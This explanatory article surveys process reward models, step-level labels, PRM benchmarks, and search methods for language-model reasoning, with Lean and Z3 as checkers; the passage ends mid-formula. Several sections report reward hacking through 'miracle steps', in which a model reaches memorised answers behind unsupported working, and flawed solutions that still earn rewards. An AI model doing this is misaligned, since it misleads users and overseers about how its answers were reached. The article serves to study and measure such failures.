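# Step-level rewards and checkable representations of reasoning in language models

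## Background: steps, rewards and checkers

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It does better on hard arithmetic and logic problems if it writes out its working before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, called this working a chain of thought, "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". When they put eight worked examples into the prompt of PaLM 540B, a Google model, it reached the best accuracy at the time on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that had extra training and a second model to check its answers.

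A step is one unit of a written solution, usually a sentence or line that makes one claim. A small shopping problem will do for illustration. Pens cost 3 and notebooks cost 5. Ana buys 4 pens and 2 notebooks and pays with 50. What is her change? Suppose a model writes:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12.
2. The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 12.
3. She buys 6 items.
4. The total is 12 + 12 = 24.
5. The change is 26.

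The right answer is 28. Step 2 is wrong.

### Right answers on wrong steps

Anyone who knows that the answer is 28 will reject this solution. A solution that contains an error but still reaches the correct answer is harder to catch. Such a solution is unsound. In a sound solution, every step follows from true premises. A step's premises are the given facts, assumptions and earlier steps that it needs in order to follow.

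Bad reasoning reaches right answers often enough to matter. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators read competition-mathematics solutions by Qwen3-4B, a small model trained on final answers alone. They sorted the flaws behind its right answers into six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was an operation whose conditions the model never checked, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 when the true solution is x = 2. In 22 cases an invalid step happened to give the right number, as when someone "simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. Other kinds included generalising from a few tested cases (21) and assuming something convenient that turned out to be true, such as that a triangle is equilateral (18). In 15 cases the error did not affect the answer, as when the model finds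 x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|. Some of these flaws are worse than others, since a teacher might take off one mark for the unchecked division, but crossing out the sixes is worthless as a method.

The sixth kind, again with 21 cases, gave the paper its title. In a "miracle step", the working wanders or breaks down, and then the correct expression appears with nothing to support it. To find out where these expressions come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 likeliest answers. Depending on the test set, these included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems. On one of the sets, the AIME competition, answers run from 0 to 999, so 64 blind guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of the problems where the model had produced miracle steps, against 63% for the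 other kinds of flaw. They suspect that the model had memorised many of the answers from its original training text. The experiment does not prove that, but it does show that the model often had a way to reach the answer without the written steps.

Larger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In a test on 32 problems, flawed reasoning lay behind 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, both OpenAI models of 2025. Mang and colleagues had picked those problems because the small model had solved them only by bad reasoning, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers more ordinary problems, with 10,734 solutions from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of correct answers came with reasoning that scored below 0.8 on the paper's quality scale, though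 these percentages depend on the cut-off. The problem was worst on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, which suggests that it is not limited to mathematics.

The gap also appears in proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which models got the answer right about 16 percentage points more often than the reasoning. Its own tests also show a gap, with models doing very well when they only have to guess whether a proof is correct and much worse when they have to justify the verdict in detail.

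### Outcome and process supervision

An outcome reward, used to train or grade a model, depends only on whether the final answer is right. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common form that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when the correct answers are already known, because no one has to read the working. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such a grading procedure for a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A program reads the final answer from a marked box, rounds numbers where necessary and compares the result with the known answer.

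The drawback is that the whole solution gets only one bit of feedback. The shopping solution earns a 0, but a learner can't tell from that score that the mistake is in step 2. It has to work out which steps were to blame from many such scores, a problem called credit assignment. Credit assignment gets harder on difficult problems, because most attempts contain a mistake somewhere and another 0 adds little information. The reward can also fail in the opposite way, as Mang and colleagues documented, since a solution that reaches 28 through two cancelling errors would earn a 1.

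Process supervision gives feedback on each step instead of only on the final answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a task in ordinary language, using GSM8K. The approaches had similar error rates on final answers. Without a second model to judge solutions, training on final answers left 23.5% of the answers wrong, and imitating human-written solutions left 22.3% wrong. The researchers also measured how many solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step, since checking the final answer would miss these errors. The rate was 12.4% for the better of two systems that began with only five worked examples and then trained on final answers, and 3.8% for the best system that learned from human solutions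 and human labels on steps. Human raters often disagreed about what counts as an error, so the direction of this difference is more reliable than its size. Depending on whether one rater or both had to object, the first rate ranged from 2.1% to 22.8% and the second from 0.5% to 7.1%.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to harder problems. Their OpenAI study, first circulated in 2023, used a stronger base model, the MATH set of competition problems and about 800,000 human labels on individual steps, and found that process supervision worked better. They used human labellers because, as they noted, there was no simple way to automate the judging of intermediate steps. Both teams also had a motive beyond accuracy. They cited a 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, *Supervise process, not outcomes*, and argued that a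 model which learns only to produce good-looking results may learn strategies that people cannot follow or would not endorse.

Human labels are too slow and expensive to collect for every solution a model writes, so both teams used them to train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM). A PRM takes a problem and a partial solution and produces a step score, a single number for the latest step. If x is the problem and y₁, y₂, … are the steps, the score of step i is s = PRM(x, y₁, …, yᵢ). The score is usually a probability between 0 and 1. A good PRM would give step 2 of the shopping solution a low score.

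### Sampling, search and reinforcement learning

A step score has two uses. The first is to help choose among sampled solutions or steps, which leaves the model that writes them unchanged. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Repeating this process from the start gives several different solutions to the same problem. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 per problem. Majority voting picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model. If 50 of the 96 solutions to the shopping problem end in 28 and 30 end in 26, it returns 28. Best-of-N search scores all N solutions with a reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. A program can also search inside a solution by sampling many candidates for the next step, keeping the one that the PRM scores highest, and continuing from there. All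 of these methods take computing time on every new problem.

The second use is reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. The policy is the model that writes the solutions, whether it is being trained or a program is searching over its outputs. In training, a reward assigns each solution a number, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward text more likely. Uesato and colleagues used a simple version called expert iteration. In its outcome-based form, the policy writes 96 solutions to each problem, a program discards those with the wrong answer, the policy trains to imitate the rest, and the process repeats. DeepSeek's method is more elaborate, but its reward can still be simple. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason without human-written solutions,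 using only rule-based rewards for correct results and for following a set format.

If a policy can raise its reward without doing better at the intended task, training will push it to do so. This is called reward hacking, and Mang and colleagues count miracle steps as a case of it. When recalled and derived answers both earn a reward of 1, training strengthens recall along with derivation. After outcome-only training, their small model solved 26.7% of AIME 2024 problems with valid reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts. The figure was 31.2 percentage points higher when only final answers were counted.

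### What Lean and Z3 do

A process reward model (PRM) learns from examples to estimate how good a reasoning step is, while a checker is a program that uses fixed rules to determine whether the step follows. The two main types of checker are proof assistants and logic solvers.

Lean is a proof assistant. People, and now AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs in its formal language, and Lean checks whether each proof holds. A small component called the kernel does the checking and nothing else. It needs proofs written out in full detail, which few people would want to write, so they use tactics, commands that build the detailed proof for them. A bug in a tactic will not make Lean accept a false theorem, because the kernel still checks whatever the tactic produces. For step 2, one could state the claim 2 × 5 = 12 and call the tactic *decide*, which settles suitable claims by computing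 them. Lean would return an error indicating that the claim is false.

An accepted proof shows that the statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms that the file uses, but any of these may hide a problem. For example, the keyword *sorry* stands in for a missing proof, and the editor can still mark a theorem as successful when it relies on an unfinished one. Listing the theorem's axioms reveals the gap. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones. For these it recommends a tool that compares the theorem with a trusted copy of its statement and can check the proof with several independently written kernels. Even then, Lean cannot determine whether the formal statement matches what its author meant.

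A step can pass the checker without being useful. AI systems now write large libraries of Lean proofs, and *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured 96 projects from OpenAI's library. It found that 40% of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than they would have been without them, even though Lean's kernel had accepted those claims. The figure for mathlib, Lean's main library, was 13%.

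Z3 is a logic solver that Microsoft Research's *Z3* page presents as a foundation for many software engineering tools. A user gives it formulas, which may include arithmetic, and it checks whether any choice of values makes all of them true at once. As Microsoft's *Basic Commands* explains, Z3 returns "sat" if such a choice exists and can then supply one, "unsat" if none exists, and "unknown" if it cannot determine the answer. Z3 can also prove claims because, as Microsoft's *Propositional Logic* explains, a formula is always true exactly when no choice of values makes its negation true. To test a step, a user asserts its premises together with the negation of its claim. If Z3 returns "unsat", the premises cannot be true while the claim is false, so the step follows. For step 2, where n is the cost of the notebooks, the user asserts that n = 2 × 5 and that n ≠ 12. Z3 returns "sat" and can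 supply the counterexample n = 10. Lean needs someone to supply a proof or a tactic that finds one, whereas Z3 searches automatically but sometimes fails to reach an answer.

Neither program accepts English, so each step must first be translated into a formal statement, a process many papers call autoformalization. The checker cannot detect a mistranslation. If the translator writes 2 × 6 where the problem has 2 × 5, Z3 will confirm that the notebooks cost 12.

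Checking a solution also requires identifying the premises each step depends on. A dependency graph shows the steps as points, with an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it. The graph makes it possible to distinguish native errors from inherited ones. A native error is a step that is wrong in itself, such as a miscalculation. An inherited error, called an "accumulation error" in some papers, is a step that follows correctly from its premises when one of those premises is wrong. For example, if a solution states that a week has eight days and concludes that two weeks have sixteen, the first step is a native error and the second is an inherited error. A checkable representation is a structured form of a solution that states claims, premises and rules so that a program can test each step separately.

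A PRM requires none of this. It can take any text on any subject, as the policy wrote it, and return a number for each step, which is a large practical advantage if the numbers are good enough. Can one number per step guide search and training, and what would a checker need instead?

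## What a step score measures and where its labels come from

A step score may estimate whether the step is correct, how likely the solution is to end in the right answer, or how much the step changed that likelihood. Papers call all three "process rewards", and a PRM learns whichever one its training labels record.

### Correctness, value and progress

As before, x is the problem and y₁, y₂, … are the steps. Write a* for the right answer. The correctness of step i is

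cᵢ = 1 if yᵢ is right, given x and the steps before it, and 0 otherwise.

A PRM for correctness outputs its estimate of the probability that cᵢ = 1. Nothing that comes after the step can change cᵢ.

The probability of reaching the right answer from here, which researchers usually call the value, is

Vᵢ = P(final answer = a* | x, y₁, …, yᵢ).

This probability depends on which model writes the remaining steps. A strong model recovers from mistakes more often than a weak one, so the same step can have a high value with the strong model and a low value with the weak one.

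Progress is the change in value that the step makes:

Aᵢ = Vᵢ − Vᵢ₋₁,

where V₀ is the probability before the first step. In reinforcement learning this difference goes by the name of advantage.

The table below applies all three to the shopping solution, whose right answer is 28. The values are invented for illustration.

| Step | Correctness | Value (invented) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing written yet | – | 0.80 | – |
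| 1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 2. The notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 12 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.65 |
| 3. She buys 6 items | 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 4. The total is 12 + 12 = 24 | 1 or 0 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| 5. The change is 26 | 1 or 0 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The value after step 2 is above 0 because the model that continues the solution may notice the error and redo the sum. Step 2 scores badly on all three quantities. The quantities differ on step 3, which is true but has a low value because of the error in step 2, and makes no progress because the solution doesn't need the number of items. Steps 4 and 5 follow from the lines before them but state false amounts, so whether they count as correct depends on a convention. Progress is negative at step 4, on the assumption that a model which has already added up a total is less likely to go back and check the notebooks.

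Value also mixes the quality of a step with the difficulty of the problem. If a model solves some olympiad problem 5% of the time, a perfect first step may have a value of 0.06. Conversely, Mang and colleagues' miracle steps have a correctness of 0 but a value close to 1, and they make a great deal of progress. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) sort labelling methods by whether they record value or correctness, and point out that a logically correct step does not necessarily make the right answer more likely.

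When the progress scores for a whole solution are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final value minus V₀. In the table, the sum is 0 − 0.80 = −0.80. Progress therefore divides the outcome reward among the steps, which is the goal of credit assignment. It also gives a sound solution and a lucky one the same total if both reach the right answer to the same problem.

Whether step scores measure correctness or value affects how they should be combined into a score for the solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Multiplying values makes little sense, because a flawless solution to a hard problem might have values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, whose product is 0.018. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of combining scores for several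 PRMs. Using only the last score worked much better than taking the product or the minimum when the training labels recorded value, but worse when the labels came from humans or a judge model. This is good evidence that PRMs with the same form of output learn different things depending on their labels. Some newer designs, which Liu and colleagues list, avoid confusing the two quantities by giving the PRM separate outputs for correctness and value.

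### Human labels

Human labellers can judge correctness directly, though their instructions often ask for something more. PRM800K, the dataset from Lightman and colleagues, labels each step in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same criteria and also moves towards the solution. Any other step is negative. In the shopping solution, step 1 would be positive, step 2 negative, and the count of six items at best neutral. Correctness therefore separates neutral steps from negative ones, and progress separates positive steps from neutral ones. When the team turned the labels into scores, it got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive, which discards the information about progress.

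For about 95% of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step, so steps 3 to 5 of the shopping solution would have no labels. This saved labour and kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple, because both methods then give the same information about a correct solution, and only process supervision shows where an incorrect one first goes wrong.

The team mostly showed labellers solutions that its current PRM had scored highly but that had wrong answers, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in the right answer, although 73.1% of the individual steps are correct. Labellers could see the right final answer but no reference solution. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of 30 test questions, so qualified labellers could still disagree with the researchers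 fairly often.

Other labelling schemes mix correctness and value more explicitly. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses a definition from Uesato and colleagues, under which a step contains a significant error if its reasoning is incorrect (correctness) or if the right answer can no longer be reached without revising the step (value).

### Monte Carlo labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with sampling. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", so their labels measure value. A language model called the completer takes the solution up to step i and finishes it N times, which gives N final answers a₁, …, a_N. There are then two ways to label the step:

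hard label = 1 if at least one aⱼ equals a*, and 0 otherwise;

soft label = (number of aⱼ equal to a*) / N.

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which means it comes from repeated random trials. If N = 8 and 7 of the 8 completions after step 1 of the shopping solution end in 28, the soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1. If 2 of the 8 completions after step 2 correct the mistake and end in 28, the soft label drops to 0.25 but the hard label is still 1. Training on the hard label therefore teaches the PRM to score 2 × 5 = 12 as a good step.

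That outcome is likely. If the true value after step 2 is 0.20, as in the table, at least one of 8 completions will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. With 4 completions the probability is 59%, so more sampling makes the hard label worse here. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were right 86% of the time with 4 completions. Accuracy fell as they added more completions, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept improving with more completions, but PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

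The hard label can also mark a correct step as wrong. If a correct step on a difficult problem has a value of only 0.05, all 8 completions fail about 66% of the time. GSM8K problems are easy, so the 86% figure provides little information about this kind of error.

Wang and colleagues built a dataset about four times the size of PRM800K, with some 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. Labeling the steps takes a lot of computing time, since a six-step solution needs 48 completions at N = 8 completions per step. OmegaPRM, a later method in Liu and colleagues' survey, reduces this time by using binary search to look for the first error. It tests the middle of the solution. If some completions from there succeed, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first.

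Monte Carlo values can also supply labels for progress. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) labels a step as positive if the estimated value rises enough relative to the step before. The researchers checked 450 labels by hand and corrected 46, about 10%. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels steps with a statistical measure that favours those that move the model towards the known answer. PRMs trained on these labels located errors better than those trained on Monte Carlo labels.

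### Labels from judge models and from outcomes

A third source of labels is another language model, which judges each step of the solution. The judge can assess correctness directly without knowing the right answer, but any systematic errors in its labels carry over to the PRM. The labels also depend on how the judge understands the question it is asked. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for systems that search for documents before they answer, using labels from a judge called QwQ-32B. In a check of 50 solutions, the research team agreed with the judge on 84% of steps. The judge was also compared with a frontier model using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for search steps and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The last figure is rough, because reasoning steps made up 10% of that check. But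 the judge had to decide whether each reasoning step provided "new useful information", a question about progress that is apparently hard to answer consistently.

A PRM can do better than the judge it learns from. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a PRM that learns from a language model's own assessments, with no outside labels. It beat the same kind of model acting as a judge by 8 to 14 percentage points at locating errors, depending on the problem set. Labels can also come from formal checkers such as Z3, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes among the automatic sources.

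It is even possible to get step scores from outcome labels alone. The method needs two language models, a fixed reference model π_ref and a trainable model π_θ that usually starts as a copy of it. The implicit reward of step i is

rᵢ = β log [ π_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / π_ref(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ],

where β is a scaling constant. The reward is positive if the trained model gives the step a higher probability than the reference model does. Suppose the reference model gives step 2 of the shopping solution a probability of 0.10 and the trained model gives it 0.02. With β = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the reward is 0.1 × log 0.2, or about −0.16.

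The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the step rewards add up to the log-ratio for the whole solution. Training raises this total for solutions with right answers and lowers it for those with wrong ones, so it produces step rewards without any step labels. According to Liu and colleagues, ImplicitPRM established the idea in 2024. In 2025, Cui and colleagues introduced PRIME, which applies the idea in reinforcement learning. PRIME computes the log-ratio for each token and keeps training π_θ on the policy's newest solutions and their outcome labels.

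Of the three quantities, the implicit reward is closest to progress, because each term is the change in a running total whose final value predicts the outcome. Outcome labels constrain only the final total, so whether the model assigns blame to the right step depends on what it can learn from many different solutions.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary reward models, which were also trained without step labels. It takes the model's score at the end of each step and counts the step as correct if the change from the previous score exceeds a threshold. This uses progress as a proxy for correctness, so a true statement that makes no progress, such as "She buys 6 items", counts as correct only if the threshold is below zero.

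### Locating the first error

To test whether a PRM can detect wrong steps, researchers need solutions in which they already know where the errors are. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote for problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest error in each. The team kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed. They dropped about 30% of the annotated solutions, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases that people find hardest to judge.

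A scorer must name the first wrong step or declare the solution free of errors. A PRM does this by way of a threshold: the first step that scores below, say, 0.5 is its answer. Some scorers have no natural threshold, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) picks the one that works best on the MATH part of the benchmark, which gives such scorers a little help. If a is the accuracy on solutions with an error and b the accuracy on solutions without one, the benchmark score is their harmonic mean,

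F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A scorer that approves everything gets a low F1. One PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data passed 95% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 4% of the flawed ones, so its F1 was 7.7.

ProcessBench also measures how often solutions with right answers contain wrong steps. Annotators found an error in 3.5% of such solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The solutions came from 2024 models, and newer models make fewer mistakes on these problems. But errors become more common as the problems get harder, which is a problem for Monte Carlo labels because they rely on the assumption that steps leading to a right answer are correct.

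Zhang and colleagues, from the same Qwen team at Alibaba that built ProcessBench, tested that assumption. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from different sources, then tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 search, which was graded on final answers alone.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
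| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Humans, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| No PRM, majority vote | – | – | 66.2 |

The PRM trained on human labels located errors best, with less than a third of the data. The Monte Carlo and judge labels can be compared most directly because they cover the same solutions. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scored higher than the judge-trained PRM on GSM8K (74.0 to 60.9) but lower on OlympiadBench (19.4 to 39.4). On OlympiadBench, it flagged an error in more than half of the error-free solutions, compared with 3% for the judge-trained PRM. One would expect this if correct steps on hard problems often get a label of 0 because every completion fails.

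The team then kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the judge placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Monte Carlo labels worked best when a step counted as wrong only if all 8 completions failed. After filtering, hard labels clearly beat soft ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to soft labels giving many correct steps a score below 1, which makes it harder for the PRM to learn to distinguish correct steps from wrong ones.

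### Why best-of-N misleads

In the best-of-8 column, Qwen's Monte Carlo PRM ranks first among the PRMs and the one with human labels ranks third. The PRMs' scores span only 1.6 points, which is too small a range to read much into the exact order, and none of them beats a simple majority vote. More importantly, the best-of-8 scores don't reveal differences of 28 points in the ability to locate errors.

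Best-of-N evaluation scores a PRM on whether it picks solutions with right answers, even if their reasoning is wrong. A PRM can therefore score lower for rejecting a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues looked separately at the ProcessBench solutions with right answers and wrong steps. Apart from their own final models, the best open PRM they tested was trained on PRM800K and found the error in 38.2% of these solutions. The two trained on implicit rewards found it in 23.5% and 27.4%. Four of the PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so these PRMs were behaving much like outcome reward models.

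This also helps to explain a disagreement in the literature. Wang and colleagues found that their Monte Carlo data beat PRM800K, but they measured this by best-of-N. They offered two other explanations, that their dataset was larger and that the solutions in PRM800K came from a different model than the ones they were testing. Best-of-N is a fair test for someone who only wants more right answers, but it cannot show that a PRM checks steps.

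Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, reached the same conclusion in a different way. Across seven PRMs, the correlation between scores on their benchmark and best-of-8 accuracy was −0.05. Their benchmark measures which kinds of flaw a scorer misses. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite them to contain one of eight kinds of flaw, such as a missing condition, a contradiction between steps or a circular argument. A ninth category has no flaws and tests whether the scorer accepts several correct solutions to the same problem. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. Random guessing scores 50, people scored 83.8, and the best model of early 2025 scored 68.8. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged the inserted flaw correct and reasonable in just over 92% of them, so errors in the benchmark explain part of the gap between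 these scores and 100.

Many PRMs approved too many flawed steps. ReasonEval-7B was right about 95.5% of the correct steps but only 21.2% of the flawed ones. The Qwen team's largest PRM scored lowest on redundancy, at 50.4, which is no better than guessing, compared with an average of 73.9 on plainly false or inconsistent steps. Song and colleagues treat this as a weakness in the PRM, but the low score comes at least partly from a mismatch between two of the quantities in the table. A redundant step can be correct, so a PRM that measures correctness should approve "She buys 6 items", and it then loses points on a benchmark that counts redundant steps as errors.

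### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The final Qwen models, trained on the filtered labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion, far above earlier PRMs. The two PRMs with implicit rewards had scored about 31. When *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several PRMs in September 2026, a Qwen PRM still had the best overall result, although the paper's new method beat it by 4.2% on the MATH problems. The paper attributes Qwen's lead to large-scale step labels. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels did very badly in the same comparison.

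General reasoning models are better at this than most PRMs. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench with only a prompt to criticise each step, and *GPRM* (November 2026) still lists that figure for comparison. PRMs have begun to use the same approach. *GPRM* writes an analysis of each step before giving a verdict, and takes its earlier verdicts into account when judging the next step. This is slower, because the model has to generate the analysis first, whereas a conventional PRM can score a whole solution in a single pass.

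The gap is wider on harder material. *Hard2Verify* (2025) contains frontier models' solutions to recent open-ended mathematics problems, with step labels that took people more than 500 hours to produce. The verifier judges every step, and its score is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps it catches and the share of correct steps it passes. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), GPT-5 scores 85.8 on this measure, and GPT-5.4 scores 83.9 with a different prompt. The strongest PRMs in the original tests scored between 35 and 60.

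Strong models also miss errors when they check proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both write and check advanced proofs. The proofs it wrote had relatively few errors of reasoning or structure, and failed mostly because it chose the wrong strategy. When it checked proofs, it missed many errors of reasoning and structure.

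## Choosing among solutions with step scores

A program can use step scores to search for better answers without changing the policy. Best-of-N search uses the scores after the solutions are complete, while beam search and tree search use them while the solutions are being generated.

### Best-of-N and the rules for combining scores

Picking the best of N solutions requires a rule for reducing each solution's step scores to a single number. One rule uses the minimum, which is the score of the weakest step. Another uses the product, treating the scores as probabilities to estimate the chance that every step is right. A third uses only the last score.

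These rules can disagree. Suppose that the policy writes three solutions to the shopping problem, all ending in the right answer, 28, and that a PRM gives them these invented scores:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: five short, correct steps | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| B: three correct steps, the last with two sums in it | 0.97, 0.97, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
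| C: 2 × 5 = 12, then 12 + 12 = 22, so the change is 28 | 0.95, 0.40, 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.99 |

Ranking solutions by their minimum step score selects A. Ranking by the product of the scores selects B, because every extra step lowers the product even when the step is fine. Ranking by the last score selects C, whose two errors cancel. A test that grades only final answers would rate the three rules equally here.

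The choice of rule matters more for some PRMs than for others. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) got the best results from the last score in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. Their PRM learned from soft Monte Carlo labels, which agrees with the Qwen team's finding that the last score suits PRMs that estimate value. Taking only the last score makes a PRM work like an outcome reward model, which gives one score to a whole solution, but their PRM still beat an outcome reward model built from the same base model. Snell and colleagues suggest that training on steps may mostly help the model represent solutions better.

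A variant called weighted best-of-N adds up the scores of solutions that share a final answer. If one solution ending in 26 scores 0.9 and two ending in 28 score 0.6 and 0.5, plain best-of-N returns 26 and the weighted version returns 28.

The best-known evidence for best-of-N with a PRM comes from Lightman and colleagues. Their policy, a version of GPT-4, generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Choosing with the PRM gave the right answer to 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. Because the two reward models were trained on different data, the team also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of human labellers, and process supervision again did better. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions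 per question, the large PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

A PRM can find a correct answer that is too rare to win a vote. In one hand-picked example, the policy solved a trigonometry problem in about 1 of every 1,000 attempts, and the PRM ranked a correct solution first. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because by early 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* reported 97.3% on the same 500 problems with a single attempt at each.

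### Beam search

Best-of-N spends as much on a solution that goes wrong in its first line as on a good one. Beam search uses the scores earlier. In the version that Snell and colleagues tested, with a budget of N = 16 and a width of M = 4, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 candidates for the first step.
2. The PRM scores them, and the program keeps the N/M = 4 best.
3. The policy writes M = 4 different next steps for each of these, which makes 16 two-step beginnings.
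4. The program repeats the scoring and expansion until the solutions end, or for at most 40 rounds, and then applies weighted best-of-N to the results.

If some partial solutions contain 2 × 5 = 12, a good PRM will give them low scores, and the search will drop them before the policy generates the total. Beam search needs a score that estimates value, because it has to keep the partial solutions most likely to reach a correct answer. A PRM that measures only correctness could fill the beam with true but useless steps such as "She buys 6 items".

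Lookahead search is meant to estimate each candidate's value more accurately. The policy continues each candidate for up to k further steps, and the program judges the candidate by the PRM's score at the end of that continuation. This takes about k + 1 times as much compute as beam search.

Snell and colleagues compared the methods on the same 500 MATH problems, with a PaLM 2 model as the policy and budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

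The results varied greatly with problem difficulty, which the averages don't show. The team sorted the problems into five groups by how often the policy solved them unaided. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew. It consistently beat best-of-N on the third and fourth groups, and no method made much progress on the hardest. They argue that guidance helps on harder problems because the policy rarely finds the right answer by chance. On easy problems, they argue, the PRM's judgements are mostly right, and further search amplifies the flaws in its scoring. Some of the solutions that search selected ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

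Choosing the method according to problem difficulty let the team nearly match best-of-N with 64 solutions while using only 16. That count excludes the 2,048 solutions per problem they drew to measure difficulty.

### Why more search can make results worse

Suppose that a PRM gives a very high score to 1 in 100 wrong solutions. On a hard problem where nearly every solution is wrong, a set of 4 contains such a solution about 4% of the time. A set of 256 contains one about 92% of the time, and best-of-N will probably choose it unless a right solution scores even higher. The PRM is just as accurate in both cases. Majority voting is less exposed, because a misjudged solution still gets only one vote. (A formal checker such as Lean can also do the selecting, and drawing more samples does not make a false proof pass.)

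Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, put this into a formula. They write the score of candidate i as

sᵢ = qᵢ + eᵢ,

where qᵢ is its true quality and eᵢ is a random error with standard deviation σ. Suppose that one of n candidates is right and its quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The right candidate's error is zero on average, but the best score among the n − 1 wrong ones benefits from a lucky error of roughly

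σ √(2 ln(n − 1)).

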